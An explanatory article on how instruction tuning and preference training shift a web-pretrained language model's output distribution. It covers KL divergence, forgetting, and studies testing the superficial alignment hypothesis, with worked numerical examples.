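# The shift from web-scale pretraining to narrow instruction and preference data, and its effect on a language model's abilities

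## Pretraining, fine-tuning and the measures of change

Developers build a chat assistant in two stages. They first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words, mostly from the web, which produces a base model. They then train the base model on a far smaller collection of instructions, example answers and judgements about which answers are better. This second stage, called post-training, turns the base model into one that replies to people. As the training text changes abruptly between the two stages, some of the model's abilities improve and others decline.

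*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, shows how a base model and a post-trained version of it continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, Meta's base model, named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline under an internet gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training that base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models gave the correct name, but they differ in what text they make likely to come after it.

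### Tokens and the prediction loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand entries. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next in some existing text. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and the average penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

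L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a token the model gave a probability of one half and 4.6 for one it gave a probability of one in a hundred. An optimiser then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss on the current batch of text. The loss is calculated only from that batch, so it does not include any measure of what the model could do before.

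### The stages in order

The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the data for every training stage is public. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from web crawls and academic PDFs. The optimiser minimises cross-entropy on every token, which produces a general predictor of text.

Midtraining comes next and uses the same loss on a different data mixture. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, define it as an intermediate phase that keeps some general text while adding more specialised material such as code, mathematics or instructions. It is shorter than pretraining and typically longer than fine-tuning. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, and another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, were used to teach the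 model to handle long documents. The Olmo team deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the midtraining mixture, so the model they released as "Base" had already been trained on both. A published base model may therefore have been trained on more than raw web text, which matters for any experiment that uses one as a baseline.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate demonstrations, each a prompt paired with an answer. When the prompts are instructions and the answers are good, the usual term is instruction tuning. A template wraps each message in special tokens that mark whether it comes from the user or the assistant. The loss is still cross-entropy, but developers usually count it only on the answer. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that runs the later stages of the smaller OLMo 2 1B, lists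 the objective for this stage as cross-entropy on assistant tokens. The model still reads the prompt as context, but it gets no practice in predicting what a user would write. In longer conversations, according to Lambert, some developers count the loss on every assistant turn and others only on the last. The resulting model answers when addressed and then stops.

The last stages replace imitation with judgement. Preference data consist of prompts with two or more answers and a verdict on which is better. In the older recipe, developers first train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, by minimising

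−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other. Reinforcement learning then has the language model write its own answers and raises the probability of those that score well, with a penalty for moving away from a frozen earlier copy, the reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. For mathematics or code a program can check the answer, and its verdict can serve as the reward. OLMo 2 1B went through SFT, then DPO, then two rounds of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

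Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it has just sampled, as in reinforcement learning, and off-policy when the answers come from elsewhere, as in most SFT.

Post-training uses far fewer tokens than the earlier stages of training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures for two open model families. Olmo 3 used about 45 billion tokens in post-training, roughly 0.7 per cent of what came before. SmolLM3, a small model, used 37.5 billion, or about 0.3 per cent of the 11.2 trillion it had seen by the end of midtraining. Token counts understate the effort, though, because post-training involves many trial runs and, in reinforcement learning, a great deal of sampling. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning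 for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, used around 5 per cent as much computation as pretraining, and expects the share to keep growing.

### Two ways in which the data shift

In machine learning, distribution shift means that the data a model is used on differ statistically from its training data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes several kinds, of which two matter most here. In covariate shift, the inputs change, but the correct output for any given input does not. In concept shift, the correct output for the same input changes. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons, which look different but have the same correct labels.

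Going from web text to instruction data changes both the inputs and the right continuation. Requests addressed to an assistant, inside a template, replace news stories, forum threads and product pages. A question on a web page may be followed by another question, as on an exam sheet, or by a username or an advertisement, while in a demonstration it is followed by an answer. The prompt about the president is an example of the second kind of change, because both models received the same words and only the suitable continuation differed.

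*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes language models as fairly resilient to mild covariate shift, whereas a concept shift changes the mapping from input to text and may call for fine-tuning on new examples. A model trained on varied text will probably cope with an oddly worded request. But it may follow a question with another exam question instead of an answer, unless further training or a cue in the prompt makes a direct answer more likely.

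Covariate shift and concept shift cannot necessarily be measured separately and added up. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined where the inputs of the two data sets do not overlap. For example, a prompt full of role markers may have no exact counterpart in the web text, in which case there is no earlier "right continuation" to compare with. Data shift here means the whole difference between the two bodies of text.

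### Forgetting

Forgetting is a drop, after further training, in performance on something the model could do before. The term applies whether the ability is gone from the weights or only harder to reach. Backward transfer is the opposite, a rise in performance on something the later stage did not directly train.

Research on the subject began with the small "connectionist" networks that psychologists used as models of memory. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained such a network on the 17 single-digit sums involving 1, and then on those involving 2. Its score on the first set fell from 100 to 20 per cent within five trials of the second round of training and reached zero by the fifteenth, according to French (1999), *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. French attributed this "catastrophic" forgetting to the way networks store everything they learn in a single set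 of shared weights, which is also what lets them generalise.

Researchers mostly measure forgetting in language models in one of two ways. Some compare benchmark scores before and after fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026), for instance, averages the drop in accuracy over tasks other than the one used for training. Others track the pretraining loss, which is the cross-entropy on held-out text like the pretraining data. Liu and colleagues did this with a one-billion-parameter model pretrained on C4, a large collection of web pages. Its loss on unseen C4 pages was 2.90 after fine-tuning on LIMA, a small set of instructions and answers, and 3.20 after fine-tuning on science questions. This means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the true next token was about a quarter lower for the model fine-tuned on science questions than for the one fine-tuned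 on LIMA.

These measures can give conflicting results. A fine-tuned model may predict web pages worse without losing any knowledge, because it now assigns more probability to answers where web pages have other text. A benchmark score can drop because the scoring program does not recognise the new format of the model's answers. A model can also lose an ability that nobody tested.

### Drift and KL divergence

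Data shift is a fact about two bodies of text, and one can estimate it without training anything: Liu and colleagues compared corpora by how often individual tokens occur in them. Drift concerns the model. It is the amount by which the fine-tuned model's output probabilities have moved from the base model's, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes y,

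D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is also lopsided, because the average runs over outcomes as P would produce them, so D(P ‖ Q) and D(Q ‖ P) generally differ. That gives two measures of drift:

- Forward KL is D(base ‖ tuned). It grows large when the tuned model has nearly ruled out continuations that the base model found likely.
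- Reverse KL is D(tuned ‖ base). It grows large when the tuned model often writes things that the base model found unlikely.

Suppose a base model answers a question directly with probability 0.10 and does something else with probability 0.90, and fine-tuning changes these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01. With these as the only two outcomes, forward KL is about 3.8 and reverse KL about 2.2. If fine-tuning instead reduces the probability of "something else" to zero, forward KL becomes infinite, while reverse KL rises only to about 2.3 because the base model already gave the direct answer a probability of 0.10.

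For whole answers, nobody can sum over every possible text, so researchers sample answers from the first model, P, and average the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give them. The resulting KL figure depends on the prompts, since a model may have changed a lot on questions like those in its fine-tuning data and hardly at all on Python code. It also depends on whether it is a total for the whole answer or an average per token, since longer answers accumulate more divergence, and on which model the change is measured from. The penalty in reinforcement learning is usually a reverse KL to the reference model, which, Lambert notes, is most often the instruction-tuned model. A model can therefore stay close to its reference while both are some way from the base model.

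The names of the two directions are a trap. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, use "forward" and "reverse" as above, relative to the base model. Chen and colleagues name them relative to the training target, the ideal distribution of answers that training aims at, and Lambert does the same when he compares SFT with reinforcement learning. In that usage forward KL is D(target ‖ tuned), and SFT minimises it, because

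cross-entropy = D(target ‖ tuned) + entropy of the target

and the entropy term does not depend on the model. The statement that "SFT minimises forward KL" is then correct and implies nothing about staying near the base model. SFT can drive D(target ‖ tuned) down while D(base ‖ tuned) climbs.

### Why a short stage can matter

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes one of the first large post-training efforts, in which the company made InstructGPT from its GPT-3 models using demonstrations, comparisons and a reward model. This training used less than 2 per cent of the computation and data of pretraining, yet evaluators preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI suggested that so little training mostly "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do and can teach it little that is new.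 The training also made the models worse at some academic language tasks, an effect OpenAI called an alignment tax.

The loss function partly explains why post-training can weaken some abilities even if it only unlocks others that the model already has. During plain SFT, the loss contains no term for web text, so it does not penalize an update that helps with the demonstrations but harms something else. The shared weights that French described make such side effects likely. The damage need not be proportional to the number of tokens, because a few large steps in a harmful direction can undo more than many small steps in a harmless one.

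There are equally good reasons to expect little damage. The base model in Lambert's example already put George W. Bush first, so training on a demonstration with that answer should mainly change what follows the name. When a model already gives the desired answer a fairly high probability, the loss is low and training has less to correct, even if the fine-tuning data looks very different from web pages. French cites connectionist work by Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington in which catastrophic interference disappeared once a network had first trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain, presumably because new examples then resembled what it had already learned. A modern base model has had that kind of preparation on an enormous scale, but it can still forget. The remaining questions are how far a given set of narrow data moves a model, and how much of that movement affects abilities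 the data never exercised.

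## How fine-tuning data differ from web text

How much fine-tuning data differ from web text depends on which difference one measures. A set of cookery questions with good answers uses much the same words as a cookery forum, but the forum has many authors, drifts off the subject and leaves some questions unanswered. A collection of Python functions shares far fewer words with the forum, but may contain no replies to users.

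Olmo 3 is still a good model to work from. The Allen Institute (Ai2) has since released a newer open suite, but it contains only base models, so there is no instruction or preference stage to compare (*Introducing Olmicro*, November 2026).

### Amount, subjects and length

Ettinger and colleagues break down Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens by source. The average lengths below are the number of tokens in each source pool divided by the number of documents in it.

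| Source | Share of pretraining tokens | Average document length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% | about 840 |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | about 9,600 |
| Code from GitHub | 6.9% | about 820 |
| Mathematical web pages | 2.6% | about 1,600 |
| Research papers in LaTeX | 0.9% | about 5,400 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | about 550 |

"Web text" is a loose name for what a base model learns from. Nearly a quarter of the tokens come from PDFs, code and other special collections, and the web pages are themselves a selection. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion crawled documents and removed 84.6 per cent of them with rules against spam, adult sites, repetitive text and languages other than English. Removing duplicates then left 9.7 billion documents.

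Midtraining was about a sixtieth the size of pretraining, and post-training less than a hundredth. Experiments on forgetting often use far less data. Liu and colleagues used fine-tuning sets of 1,000 instructions with answers (LIMA), 5,000 Python functions, 7,500 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 13,679 science questions (SciQ), and trained their models for four passes through each set. A result from 1,000 examples may not hold for a commercial assistant, whose developers train it on many kinds of task at once.

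The range of subjects also narrows, though less than the token counts suggest. The Olmo team sorted its web pages into 24 topics, such as politics or science and technology. Its post-training data cover a shorter list of skills, chiefly mathematics, coding, following instructions, general conversation and, for one version of the model, calling software functions. A general conversation can still be about politics or science. The narrowing is mostly in the purpose of the text. The data include many explanations and solutions, but presumably few obituaries, lists of match results or terms and conditions.

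Fine-tuning data can make a model's answers longer or shorter. Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct share a base model, and both learned from data that are narrow compared with the web. But Olmo 3 Think learned from long written-out reasoning followed by an answer, while the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct were adjusted to encourage short replies.

### Format, voice and correct answers

Web documents have no common format. A recipe, a court judgment and a forum thread each have their own layout, and sites that publish conversations mark the speakers in different ways. All the examples in a fine-tuning set use one chat template, with the same role markers and the same marker at the end of each reply.

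Fine-tuning data can differ greatly from web text in ways that are easy for a model to learn. For example, a base model that has not seen the end-of-turn marker in training gives it almost no probability. If that probability is one in a million, the loss on the marker is 13.8 nats, far higher than on a typical token of ordinary text. But the model needs no new knowledge of history or chemistry to learn to place the marker after a finished answer.

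Fine-tuning data also have a narrower range of voices than web text. Web pages have millions of authors, some of them rude, bored, mistaken or trying to sell something, and a model that predicts web text well must be able to continue writing by any of them. Demonstrations mostly have one speaker, who is informed and helpful. Language models wrote some of this speaker's text in Olmo 3's data, which probably makes the voice more uniform than if many people had written it.

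A question on a web page may go unanswered, or the first few replies may be wrong. In a fine-tuning demonstration, an answer nearly always follows the question, and the people who assemble the data try to make sure it is correct.

### A quiz question in two kinds of text

A small invented example shows how to quantify this last difference. The text that follows a bare quiz question falls into three categories. The third column gives the frequency of each category on web pages that put "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it.

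| What follows the question | Web text, bare question | Web text, "Q: … A:" | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer | 30% | 90% | 98% |
| Another question | 60% | 4% | 1% |
| Something else | 10% | 6% | 1% |

For the bare question, the two KL divergences are:

D(demonstrations ‖ web) = 0.98 ln(0.98/0.30) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.60) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.10)
≈ 1.160 − 0.041 − 0.023 ≈ 1.10 nats

D(web ‖ demonstrations) = 0.30 ln(0.30/0.98) + 0.60 ln(0.60/0.01) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.01)
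≈ −0.355 + 2.457 + 0.230 ≈ 2.33 nats

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The first figure is an average over demonstrations, where an answer nearly always follows. An answer is a little over three times less likely in web text, which contributes ln(0.98/0.30), or 1.18 nats, in nearly every case. The second figure is an average over web text, where the usual continuation is another question. That continuation is sixty times less likely in demonstrations, which contributes ln 60, or 4.09 nats, each time it occurs. The second figure is larger because another question is common in web text but very rare in demonstrations, whereas answers are still fairly common in web text.

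These numbers measure data shift. They would also measure drift if a base model exactly matched the web frequencies and a fine-tuned model exactly matched the demonstration frequencies. The forward KL divergence between the models would then be 2.33, and the reverse would be 1.10.

On the invented figures in the third column, putting the question between "Q:" and "A:" lowers D(demonstrations ‖ web) to 0.05 nats and D(web ‖ demonstrations) to 0.09. These four characters remove about 95 per cent of the gap without any training. The base model could already predict answers, but the bare question did not indicate which kind of page it came from.

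Base models can answer questions in a suitable format. Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 before any post-training, and it scored 75.3 out of 100 on Jeopardy questions that call for a written answer. But the score may overstate what a model learns from web text alone, because midtraining had already included general-knowledge questions and answers.

The three categories hide everything that varies within an answer. KL divergence has a chain rule that makes the omission exact:

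D(all text) = D(categories) + Σ P(category) × D(text within that category)

If 97 per cent of the answers in demonstrations are correct, compared with 85 per cent of those that follow "A:" on the web, then splitting the answers into right and wrong adds about 0.08 nats to the KL divergence D(demonstrations ‖ web). This is more than the 0.05 nats that remained with the "Q: A:" format. Differences in tone and length would add more. The format removes most of the difference in whether an answer follows the question, but a smaller part of the difference in what kind of answer it is.

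### What is different about preference data

Preference data use prompts much like those in instruction sets, and language models usually write the answers being compared. Olmo 3's developers looked for pairs of answers with a useful contrast, and they included multi-turn conversations for the Instruct model.

A demonstration gives the model a text to reproduce, while a preference pair only ranks one text above another. The chosen answer may therefore be mediocre, and the rejected one may be good by web standards. If both answers are polite, the pair carries no direct information about politeness. If the chosen answers are systematically longer, the pairs reward length even if nobody intended it, which is presumably why the Olmo team intervened on length.

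Comparing the words of preference data with those of web pages misses much of what is new. The chosen and rejected answers can both look very much like demonstrations, and the training signal lies in the difference between them. The text of an ordinary web page has no counterpart to the label marking which answer was preferred.

### The base model's loss as a measure

The most direct practical test is to measure the base model's loss on the demonstrations. Olmo 3's developers regularly took this kind of measurement. In one set of tests, they divided a model's loss on known correct answers by the length of the answer in bytes, which allows comparison between models with different vocabularies. In another, they measured the loss on two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat, counting only the tokens that are hard to learn.

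However, this loss, like any cross-entropy, is the sum of D(demonstrations ‖ base) and the entropy of the demonstrations, which is the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. In the quiz example the entropy is only 0.11 nats, so a loss of 1.21 is nearly all mismatch. Real data sets differ greatly in entropy. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their 410-million-parameter model on each set, its loss on unseen examples was still 3.45 for LIMA but only 1.04 for GSM8K. GSM8K's worked solutions to school problems are repetitive, while LIMA's answers are open-ended. GSM8K's loss is also lower partly because it covers only the solutions, while the LIMA figure includes the users' prompts. Ranking the two sets by loss therefore does not show that LIMA is further from the web.

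It is better to measure how far the loss falls when the model trains on the demonstrations, since much of the entropy cancels when the later loss is subtracted from the earlier one. This measure is also imperfect, because a thousand examples may be too few for the loss to reach its floor, and part of the fall can come from learning subject matter.

Averaging loss over tokens can also make a completely different reply look like a tiny change, because only a small share of the tokens may change much. For example, the first few words determine whether a reply answers a question or asks another. If that choice accounts for 1.10 nats and the answer is 200 tokens long, it adds only 0.0055 nats per token to the average.

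### Comparing word counts

Liu and colleagues took an approach that needs no model. They counted how often each token occurs in two data sets and combined three comparisons of the counts into a proximity score:

score = 0.4 × cosine similarity + 0.3 × Jaccard similarity + 0.3 × Jensen–Shannon similarity

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors of token frequencies. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct tokens that occur in both sets, divided by the number that occur in either. The last part is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint. This divergence stays finite even when a token occurs in only one set. Two identical sets score 1.

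The researchers scored C4, a collection of web pages, and various midtraining mixtures against the Python, GSM8K, SciQ and LIMA sets. C4 scored 0.54 against the Python functions, and blending in code from the StarCoder collection raised this to 0.70. The researchers had first tried embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, but these gave implausible similarities between code and ordinary prose.

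Word counts ignore word order. One collection of quiz pages could put all the answers at the bottom, while another uses the same words but puts each answer directly after its question. The two collections would have identical counts and score exactly 1, even though a question is usually followed by another question in the first and by an answer in the second. The score therefore doesn't detect any of the shift in the worked example.

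Sample size also affects the score. A sample of 1,000 documents contains fewer distinct tokens than a sample of 10,000 from the same source, so the Jaccard part can fall without any difference in content. The weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have no special meaning, and a score of 0.54 does not mean that the texts are 54 per cent alike. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues say they chose the unigram definition, which is based on single tokens, "for convenience". The score still predicts fairly well which midtraining mixtures help with which tasks.

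### Whether the shift is large

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, used C4 as their general data and code, mathematics and instructions as their target data. They judged code the furthest from C4, because C4's filters remove it, and instructions the closest, because they contain the most natural language. By that measure, training a web-trained model on general instructions is a smaller change than training it on Python. The order may well reverse if the data are compared by format and purpose, because a file of Python functions is still a document for the model to continue, whereas an instruction set introduces a user, an assistant and an obligation to reply.

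Distance also depends on the pretraining corpus. Code is far from C4, but it makes up about 409 billion of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, nearly 7 per cent of the total, so fine-tuning Olmo 3 on Python would repeat a kind of text already common in its pretraining. Basque is more clearly distant, since it makes up 0.035 per cent of Common Crawl, the web archive from which C4 and most of Olmo 3's pages come. In later experiments with Meta's Llama 3 models, Kotha and Liang chose Basque and records of web navigation as their rare targets. Meta has not released the pretraining data, so they based this choice on common practice and Meta's technical report. They acknowledge that the similarity of two data distributions is difficult to quantify.

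Instruction-like text has meanwhile become part of how developers build pretraining corpora. The Olmo team kept deliberate "task" data, such as question–answer pairs and chats, out of the main pretraining stage. There was too little of it to matter at that scale, and it has an outsized effect on test scores, which would have made other data sources harder to compare. But the team also trained a classifier to rate the quality of web pages, and its examples of good text came from:

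- OpenHermes, a set of instructions and answers
- ELI5, a set of questions and plain-language explanations from Reddit
- UltraChat and WildChat, the two collections of chatbot conversations

The examples of poor text were ordinary web pages. The team used the ratings to filter the web data and to repeat highly rated pages more often. Pages that read like an assistant's answers were therefore more likely to enter the pretraining mixture, even without a chat template. The crawls also run to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, so some pages probably contain pasted chatbot replies. These details don't show how much of the corpus is question-and-answer text, and a page can be worded like a good answer and still be wrong.

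C4 dates from 2019, so an experiment that goes straight from C4 to instructions probably involves a larger shift than a current open model undergoes, especially if that model has already been trained on instructions and written-out reasoning in midtraining. Such a model has already been trained on similar subject matter and much of the same wording as a general instruction set. Large differences remain, because instruction data use a fixed template and a single voice, and almost always include a reply. A prompt can partly reproduce even these features.

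## How much the model's word-by-word predictions change

Since a suitable prompt can often get a base model to answer a question, fine-tuning may not need to change the model much. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested this by comparing chat models with their base models, token by token.

### Ranking each token under the base model

The chat model first answered a question by greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the question and the answer so far, then checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower. They averaged the results over 1,000 examples for each of three pairs of seven-billion-parameter models.

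| Base model and chat model | Post-training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 and Llama-2-chat | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-2 and Vicuna v1.5 | SFT | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral and Mistral-Instruct | SFT | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

The tokens that shifted most often included "Thank", "Hello", "However", "cannot", "sorry" and the marker that ends an answer. Factual content mostly changed little. For a question about the smallest dog breed, the base and chat versions of Llama-2 both gave "Chihuahua" the highest probability. The shift also shrank as the answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's token ranked on average among the base model's top five, and the KL divergence kept falling.

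Some of that decline comes from the procedure. The base model predicts each token from the chat model's preceding words, and an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The" is strong evidence about the kind of text that follows. At Llama-2-chat's rates, about 45 tokens in a 200-token answer would differ from the base model's top prediction, so a base model writing alone would probably diverge from the chat model's answer within the first few words.

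Lin and colleagues gave each chat model its official template, but gave the base models the question under a "Query" heading, with the answer to follow. Like the "Q: … A:" format in the quiz example, this also helped the base models by removing much of the uncertainty about whether a reply came next. A bare question would presumably have produced larger shifts in predictions.

Ranks are also a coarse measure of drift. If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.40 and the chat model gives it 0.98, the position counts as unshifted as long as the token ranks first in both models. But the change adds 0.90 nats to the answer's total difference in log-probability. Researchers have used this cumulative measure of drift to predict forgetting.

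### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin's team wanted to test an idea from *LIMA*, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues had published earlier in 2023. They had fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, totaling about 750,000 tokens. Of the demonstrations, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, 200 were written by Zhou's team, and 50 were adapted from an existing collection. The prompts were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. Zhou's team used no preference data or reinforcement learning.

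Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of five other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43 per cent of cases against GPT-4, 46 per cent against Claude, 58 per cent against Google's Bard and 65 per cent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. GPT-4 therefore gave the better answer more than half the time, but LIMA was a usable assistant after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. The workers also tended to prefer it to a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

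Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis and inferred from it that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a good base model.

### An assistant from a prompt alone

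If post-training only selects a format, a prompt might be able to select it too. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which contains a description of a helpful and honest assistant and three fixed questions with answers. One question asks for common types of renewable energy, and the answer opens with a greeting, lists five types with details and closes by inviting further questions.

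GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results from 1 to 5. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template, 3.18 with three plainly written examples and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the official chat model's 4.47. With Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, URIAL scored slightly higher than the official chat versions. The large gain over plain examples came from restyling the answers and adding the description, so it partly reflects which styles the graders score highly.

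The result did not hold up well on newer models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations graded out of 10. The official tuned model averaged higher in all nine pairs they tested. The gap was negligible for Llama-2-70B (7.20 against 7.11) but large for Llama-3-70B (8.74 against 6.40) and GPT-4 (8.99 against 6.50). Much of the gap came from the second turn, partly because URIAL's examples each contain only one exchange. Extending the examples to two turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned model's 7.73.

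Zhao and colleagues also found that much of the base model's performance depended on the sampling settings. With greedy decoding and a repetition penalty, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The base model's score was sensitive to temperature, which controls how often less probable tokens are drawn, but the tuned model's score hardly changed. Fine-tuning had apparently lowered the probability of poor continuations ranked below the top choice. Comparing only top choices under greedy decoding misses almost all of that change.

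### Few changed tokens, different answers

The case for the hypothesis rests on several claims:

- A tuned model and its base model choose the same token at most positions.
- The tokens that differ carry style, not content.
- Readers rate lightly tuned models nearly as highly as heavily tuned ones.
- A small number of examples is enough to get there.

The first claim is true of the 2023 chat models, but it supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because one token can determine the rest of an answer. Lin and colleagues themselves report that when asked whether the Facebook corporation had changed its name, Mistral-7B-Instruct replied "No", while the base model with URIAL replied "Yes" and named Meta. After "No, Facebook", almost any model would go on to deny the change, so a completely wrong answer might contain only one shifted position.

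Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team measured this effect on competition mathematics in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model was close to zero at over 98 per cent of positions for one version, SimpleRL, and at over 83 per cent for the other, DAPO, whose training put looser limits on updates. The team then let one model write and inserted a token from the other wherever the two diverged by more than a set threshold. These are the results on the AIME 2024 problems:

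| Model writing | Tokens inserted from | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Changing less than a tenth of the tokens multiplied the base model's accuracy by five. Even at the positions where DAPO and the base model diverged most, DAPO's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time, so most of those positions would count as unshifted or marginal by Lin's cut-offs.

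The better tokens were usually ones to which the base model already gave a fairly high probability, which partly supports the hypothesis. But the base model did not reliably choose them. The experiment needed a trained model to supply up to 280 choices per answer, so changing a small share of the tokens may still require a lot of learning.

How sparse the shifts are also depends on the training method. *Sparse but Critical* found much denser shifts when the same base model was trained with SFT, but in Lin's table, the two models trained with SFT alone have fewer shifted tokens than Llama-2-chat. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the two studies use different measures and training data, and Llama-2-chat also had SFT.

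### Style and substance

It is hard to say which changes are merely stylistic. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) proposed a testable definition in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They counted a change as superficial if it could be reproduced by modifying only the model's last layer, which turns its internal representation of the text into a score for each token in the vocabulary. To find these changes, they froze the rest of a Llama-2 base model and trained a modification to this layer so that the model's token probabilities matched the chat model's as closely as possible.

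| Test | Model size | Base | New last layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, accuracy | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Toxigen, toxicity score | 7B | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Toxigen, toxicity score | 13B | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

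The new layer reproduced the whole improvement in toxicity, but only a little over half of the gain in mathematics. One problem was to find the total cost of some pastries. The base model just added the three prices per dozen. With the new layer, it began "To find the total cost" and worked out each item correctly, but then wrongly added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model got the right answer, 694.

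The example also shows why style and substance are hard to separate. Writing "To find" is a stylistic change, but it led the model into a calculation it would otherwise have skipped. Something similar may happen with content. Lake, Choi and Durrett found in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that aligned models give longer answers covering information that the base model spreads over several responses, so a reader of any one base response would have seen only part of it.

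It is debatable whether the last layer should mark the limit of what counts as "superficial". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* argues that there is no reason to restrict the term to what a linear layer can read out. The layer also isn't small, with about 131 million weights in Llama-2-7B. Still, the experiment shows that some of what the chat models had learned lay deeper in the network.

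Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, fit the 2023 findings less well. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B write answers and checked how often smaller models would have chosen a different token. For a 1.5-billion-parameter base model and its instruction-tuned version, disagreement fell to about 20 per cent early in the answer, then rose to around 30 per cent and stayed there. A reasoning model of the same 1.5 billion parameters, trained on similar data, disagreed much less throughout, so the kind of training probably matters more than the difference in size.

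Disagreement was highest at the start of each sentence, at about 40 per cent, and dropped to 15 per cent within a few tokens. It typically involved words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Li and colleagues call these words stylistic, but "wait" often begins a check of the previous step, and a model that never writes it may never find its mistake. When Li and colleagues had the large model write only the first few tokens of most sentences and a small model finish them, the pair kept 86 to 100 per cent of the large model's performance on four tests.

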